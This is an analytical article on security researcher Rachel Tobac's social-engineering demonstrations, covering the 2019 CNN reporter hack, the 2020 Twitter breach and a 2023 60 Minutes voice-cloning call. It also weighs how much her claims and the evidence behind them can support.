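CNN technology reporter Donie O'Sullivan met Tobac at DEF CON in August 2019 and asked her to hack him. He tells the story in *We asked a hacker to try and steal a CNN tech reporter’s data*, a CNN article that the local station KVIA republished. CNN had published it by 18 October, when Roush (2019) drew attention to it in *CNN Business asked a hacker to steal a tech reporter’s data*.

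Tobac started from two of O'Sullivan's posts, an Instagram check-in at a hotel and a tweet about a piece of furniture. She called the companies rather than O'Sullivan. She told the furniture company that she was his wife and wanted to check his address before ordering again, then gave a wrong address, which the agent corrected. Oehrlich later brought up this call on her podcast. The hotel gave out his mobile number.

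For other calls, Tobac spoofed O'Sullivan's number and had a voice changer ready in case she needed to sound like a man. She took his hotel points and moved him from an exit row to a middle seat by the toilets on a five-hour flight. She told DevOps Institute that she had also got into his coffee card. She never needed his password or access to his email.

The furniture company's agent seems to have skipped any check and helped a caller posing as a customer's wife with a mistake. The other companies asked questions, but the answers were the kind of personal facts that Tobac considers weak proof of identity. The altered voice did not have to be very good, because a call-centre agent has never heard O'Sullivan speak and expects only that he will sound like a man.

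As usual, Tobac advised companies to confirm a caller's identity by sending the customer a code. At a university event with O'Sullivan, reported in GW Today's *Human Hacker Playbook*, she asked the audience to imagine a Gmail account that opened with just a birthday and an address. She said phone checks still worked that way.

O'Sullivan said that airlines get many calls from people in the middle of a travel emergency, and that a passenger who has to find a code may fly with another airline next time. The airline would lose that sale, while a weak check mostly harms the passenger whose seat or points disappear. That may explain why companies that already used codes online hadn't started using them for phone calls. O'Sullivan suggested that customers ask for a special password on their account, though he acknowledged that many companies don't offer one.

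He had agreed to the hack, but he does not mention any agreement from the companies. In SocialProof's penetration tests, by contrast, the client that employs the agents has hired Tobac to deceive them. CNN didn't name the companies, which protected the agents from embarrassment but also means readers cannot find out whether any of the companies changed its procedures.

Three years later, O'Sullivan asked Tobac to hack him again, and this time she used his leaked passwords, according to Optery, a company that charges to remove personal data from the web.

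### Explaining the Twitter hack

On 15 July 2020, scammers used the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama, Elon Musk, Joe Biden and others to promise to double any bitcoin people sent. This was a real crime rather than a demonstration, and Tobac commented on it.

Tobac's speaker biography calls her "one of the first to correctly predict and unpack" the 2020 Twitter hack. That looks fair, though she may not have been the very first. In CyberWire's August podcast *Many times it is less sophisticated than we think* (2020), she said she noticed the tweets about an hour into the attack. Some people were attributing the attack to a lack of multi-factor authentication on the victims' accounts, and others to an API, the interface through which outside software connects to Twitter. Tobac thought it very unlikely that Obama and Musk had both left their accounts without a hardware key. She found it simpler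 to suppose that someone had reached the admin panel, the internal tool staff use to manage accounts. Business Insider's *This professional hacker says the Twitter attack was a 'big wake-up call.'* (2020) confirms that she tweeted this theory as the attack was beginning.

Others had the same idea. At 10:15 p.m. Eastern that day, Hackett (2020) wrote in *How did Twitter's hackers do it?* that the panel was the leading theory and that screenshots of it were circulating. *Hot Take on the Twitter Hack* (2020), a Columbia University blog post written the same day, found the idea plausible because attackers had used a Twitter administrative account in 2009. Neither Business Insider nor Tobac gives a time for her tweet, so it is unclear whether she posted it before the screenshots appeared.

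The panel was only part of the explanation, because the attackers could have gained access to it by tricking an employee or by paying one. Two days after the hack, the security expert Bruce Schneier noted a report that they had bribed an insider, which Twitter denied, and wrote that "we just don't know" (*Twitter Hackers May Have Bribed an Insider*, 2020). In August he added that the attackers had used social engineering.

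Tobac told CyberWire that when she considered what she would do as the attacker, she thought of calling customer support to get an employee's login, which was close to what happened. But Business Insider's description of her tweet mentions only the panel. When an agency story on TechCentral quoted her about social engineering the next day, Twitter had already said that the attack had used it.

Tobac said she gave about 20 interviews on 15 July. O'Sullivan reposted his earlier video with her. In *Twitter Hacked in Bitcoin Scam*, the security company Trend Micro recommended the video to readers who wanted to see how simple social engineering could be.

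Many reporters asked whether a foreign government was behind the attack. Tobac says she told them that nobody knew, but that a government would probably have saved such valuable access for the November election. She also pointed to messages sent from the Dutch politician Geert Wilders's account, in which the attacker told a young woman she was hot and asked for her Snapchat name. Tobac thought this sounded like a teenager, and the main attacker turned out to be a 17-year-old from Florida. She described this reasoning in August, when his age was already public, so her account is weaker evidence of foresight than the tweet.

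#### What happened to the second factor

Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020) describes how the attackers began by phoning a small number of employees, some of whom had no access to the account tools. The attackers used those employees' logins to learn how Twitter worked internally, then went after colleagues who did have access. They targeted 130 accounts, tweeted from 45 and read the private messages of 36.

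The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated because some of the hijacked accounts belonged to cryptocurrency companies it regulates, and it published its report in October 2020. According to *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release of New York State Department of Financial Services' Report* (Cooley, 2020), the attackers claimed to be from Twitter's IT department, persuaded four employees to hand over their logins and stole over $118,000 in bitcoin. CyberScoop reported that they pretended to be helping with the VPN, the secure connection that staff used to work remotely, and sent employees to a fake login page.

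Accounts of the second factor differ:

| Source | Date | Multi-factor authentication at Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter | July 2020 | In place, and the attackers got through it |
| Tobac on CyberWire | August 2020 | In place, according to Twitter; she guesses that the attackers tricked someone out of a code and that it wasn't a hardware key |
| New York regulator, as summarised by Cooley | October 2020 | In place; logging in with the stolen details triggered authentication requests, and some employees responded |
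| Tobac on DevOps Institute's podcast | 2021 to 2023 | Missing from the employee's account, then, moments later, app-based |

Tobac's guess in August 2020, which she kept separate from what Twitter had stated, was close to correct and more accurate than her later account. The statement that the account had no second factor is wrong. "App-based" may well be right, since employees had requests to respond to, but Cooley doesn't say what kind of authentication Twitter used.

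The regulator's findings also support Tobac's case for security keys, because a key would not have worked on the fake VPN page. Cooley instead concluded that regular training in spotting phishing is critical. Tobac also wanted training, but told CyberWire that it could not solve the problem alone.

#### Her advice, and her view of Twitter

Tobac suggested that two employees approve any major decision, such as changing the email address on Obama's account. She wanted fewer people to have admin access, and software that raises an alarm when someone changes 15 addresses in two minutes. She also recommended allowing logins only from devices the company trusts, and paying staff properly so that bribes are less tempting.

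A second approver would have made the attack harder, but perhaps not impossible. The attackers got logins from four people, and if two of those logins had the right access, the attackers might have approved their own request.

Tobac called Twitter "amazing" in its response, saying it had admitted that too many people, more than 1,000 employees and contractors, could change account settings. Her assessment was generous, since Twitter's July update promised to closely review its controls but maintained that access was "strictly limited". The regulator found the access controls inadequate and noted that Twitter had no chief information security officer.

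She was more critical of the word "sophisticated", which companies tend to use after a breach to suggest that nobody could have stopped it. She thought Twitter had used it, although the statement quoted in Fortune only called the attack "coordinated". The regulator's superintendent, Linda Lacewell, agreed with her, calling the attack unsophisticated.

### A cloned voice on *60 Minutes*

Voice cloning uses AI to generate speech that sounds like a particular person. CBS first broadcast its demonstration of the technique on 21 May 2023, and a transcript of a later version is available as CBS News' *How con artists use AI, apps, social engineering to target parents, grandparents* (2023). The programme hired Tobac to target an unsuspecting colleague named Elizabeth. The correspondent, Sharyn Alfonsi, knew about the plan and provided her voice.

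Tobac found Elizabeth's mobile number on a business networking site and cloned Alfonsi's voice from television clips. She then called Elizabeth while the crew was setting up for an interview. Elizabeth's phone displayed the name "Sharyn", and the cloned voice said the Ukraine trip was on and asked for her passport number. Elizabeth read it out. When Tobac revealed the trick, Elizabeth said she had failed, and Tobac told her everybody would have fallen for it.

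Tobac had no formal check to defeat here. Elizabeth relied on the name on the screen and a voice she knew, as most people do with a colleague.

Most of the method was the same as in 2019. Tobac again researched the target, invented a routine reason to ask and faked the number she called from. Voice cloning, however, let her call someone who knew the voice she was imitating. In 2019 she called strangers, who did not know the voice of the person she claimed to be. Elizabeth worked with Alfonsi, and Tobac would presumably have had trouble convincing her with only a pitch changer.

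However, fraudsters have often succeeded without a good imitation. The same programme interviewed Susan Monahan, an 81-year-old tax preparer who lost $9,000 in June 2020 to a caller posing as her grandson. Her one doubt, which a voice clone would have removed, was that he didn't sound like Brandon. When she told him so, he said he had a cold. A second man came on the line posing as his lawyer, and Monahan seems to have paid out of fear.

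Alfonsi asked whether someone who isn't on television could be imitated as easily. Tobac answered that anybody can be spoofed, then talked about an older technique than voice cloning, in which attackers change their pitch enough to pass for a nephew. She did not say in her answer how well cloning works on someone with only a few seconds of audio online.

The staging may have helped in other ways. CBS doesn't explain how Tobac knew about the Ukraine trip, which an outsider might not have known about. CBS's transcript has only two sentences in the cloned voice, so it is hard to judge how well the clone would have worked if Elizabeth had asked a question.

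It is unclear how long the hack took. CBS reported that making the voice clone took about five minutes, while Tobac (2023) wrote in a post about the broadcast that the whole hack took five minutes, which would have to include the call. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, lists her post as Report 3187. Because CBS commissioned the hack, counts of voice-cloning frauds based on the database should exclude it.

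Tobac told viewers to be "politely paranoid" by stopping to check who sent any message that is urgent or frightening, or that asks for something sensitive. In her post, she advised people to warn their families and colleagues that callers can fake numbers and voices, and to confirm an alarming call another way, such as by text.

#### The product in the same report

Right after Tobac's segment, CBS showed software from Aura, a Boston company that sells protection against identity theft and scams. CBS disclosed that Tobac had worked as a consultant for Aura.

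Aura's chief executive, Hari Ravichandran, explained that the software asks unknown callers why they are calling and can send suspected scam calls to another family member. He said that calls from people in the user's contacts go straight through. But in the attack viewers had just watched, Tobac's call appeared on Elizabeth's phone under Alfonsi's name. CBS did not test the feature, but it would have let that call through unless Aura can also detect faked numbers, which Ravichandran did not discuss.

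### How often would it work?

Each demonstration proves that an attack can succeed, since O'Sullivan's points actually left his account and Elizabeth read out a passport number. A company that believes its agents would never fall for such a call has good reason to reconsider.

Neither shows how often such calls succeed. O'Sullivan describes the companies that gave in but does not say how many calls Tobac made or whether any agent refused her, and television producers have even less reason to include a failed call. At DEF CON, where an audience watched every attempt, many employees refused to answer or hung up.

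Tobac makes stronger claims than her demonstrations can support. She told CBS that when she does the type of attack she used on Elizabeth, "every single time, the person falls for it", but she did not say how many times she had tried. On the same assumptions as for the bank test, one success in one attempt is compatible with a true rate from about 2.5% to 100%, and ten successes in ten attempts with a rate as low as 69%. She had told Business Insider that she can often get admin access within five minutes and is rarely stopped, again without giving figures. CBS also repeated her statement that 95% of hacks begin when someone clicks a link or text or gives out information by phone, without naming a source.

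A client could measure the success rate by having someone call a random sample of its employees, using a cloned voice for half and an ordinary voice for the rest. The difference between the groups would show how much cloning adds, which a single call cannot show. Ho and colleagues ran their phishing trial in much the same way, with emails.

CBS's report has little evidence on how often criminals use cloned voices. None of the victims interviewed described one. Scott Pirrello, the San Diego prosecutor who introduced them to the programme, said only that people were "convinced" AI was playing a part. He also cited studies in which one in 20 older victims reported the fraud, so official figures would miss most cases. By September 2025, ABC News' *So-called 'grandparent scams' target senior citizens* (2025) was presenting scammers' use of AI to mimic relatives as fact.

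Tobac has a commercial interest in how the public sees these attacks. Her company sells training and tests against them, and a frightening call on national television is good advertising. Others have profited from the publicity too. Within a week of CNN's story, Sjouwerman (2019), in *CNN Says "Hack Our Reporter," and White Hat Rachel Tobac Does*, told readers of the blog of the training company KnowBe4 that its courses included videos Tobac had made with the well-known hacker Kevin Mitnick. Her interest is more reason to distrust her claim of "every single time" than her advice, because confirming a strange call with a text message is free and earns SocialProof no money.
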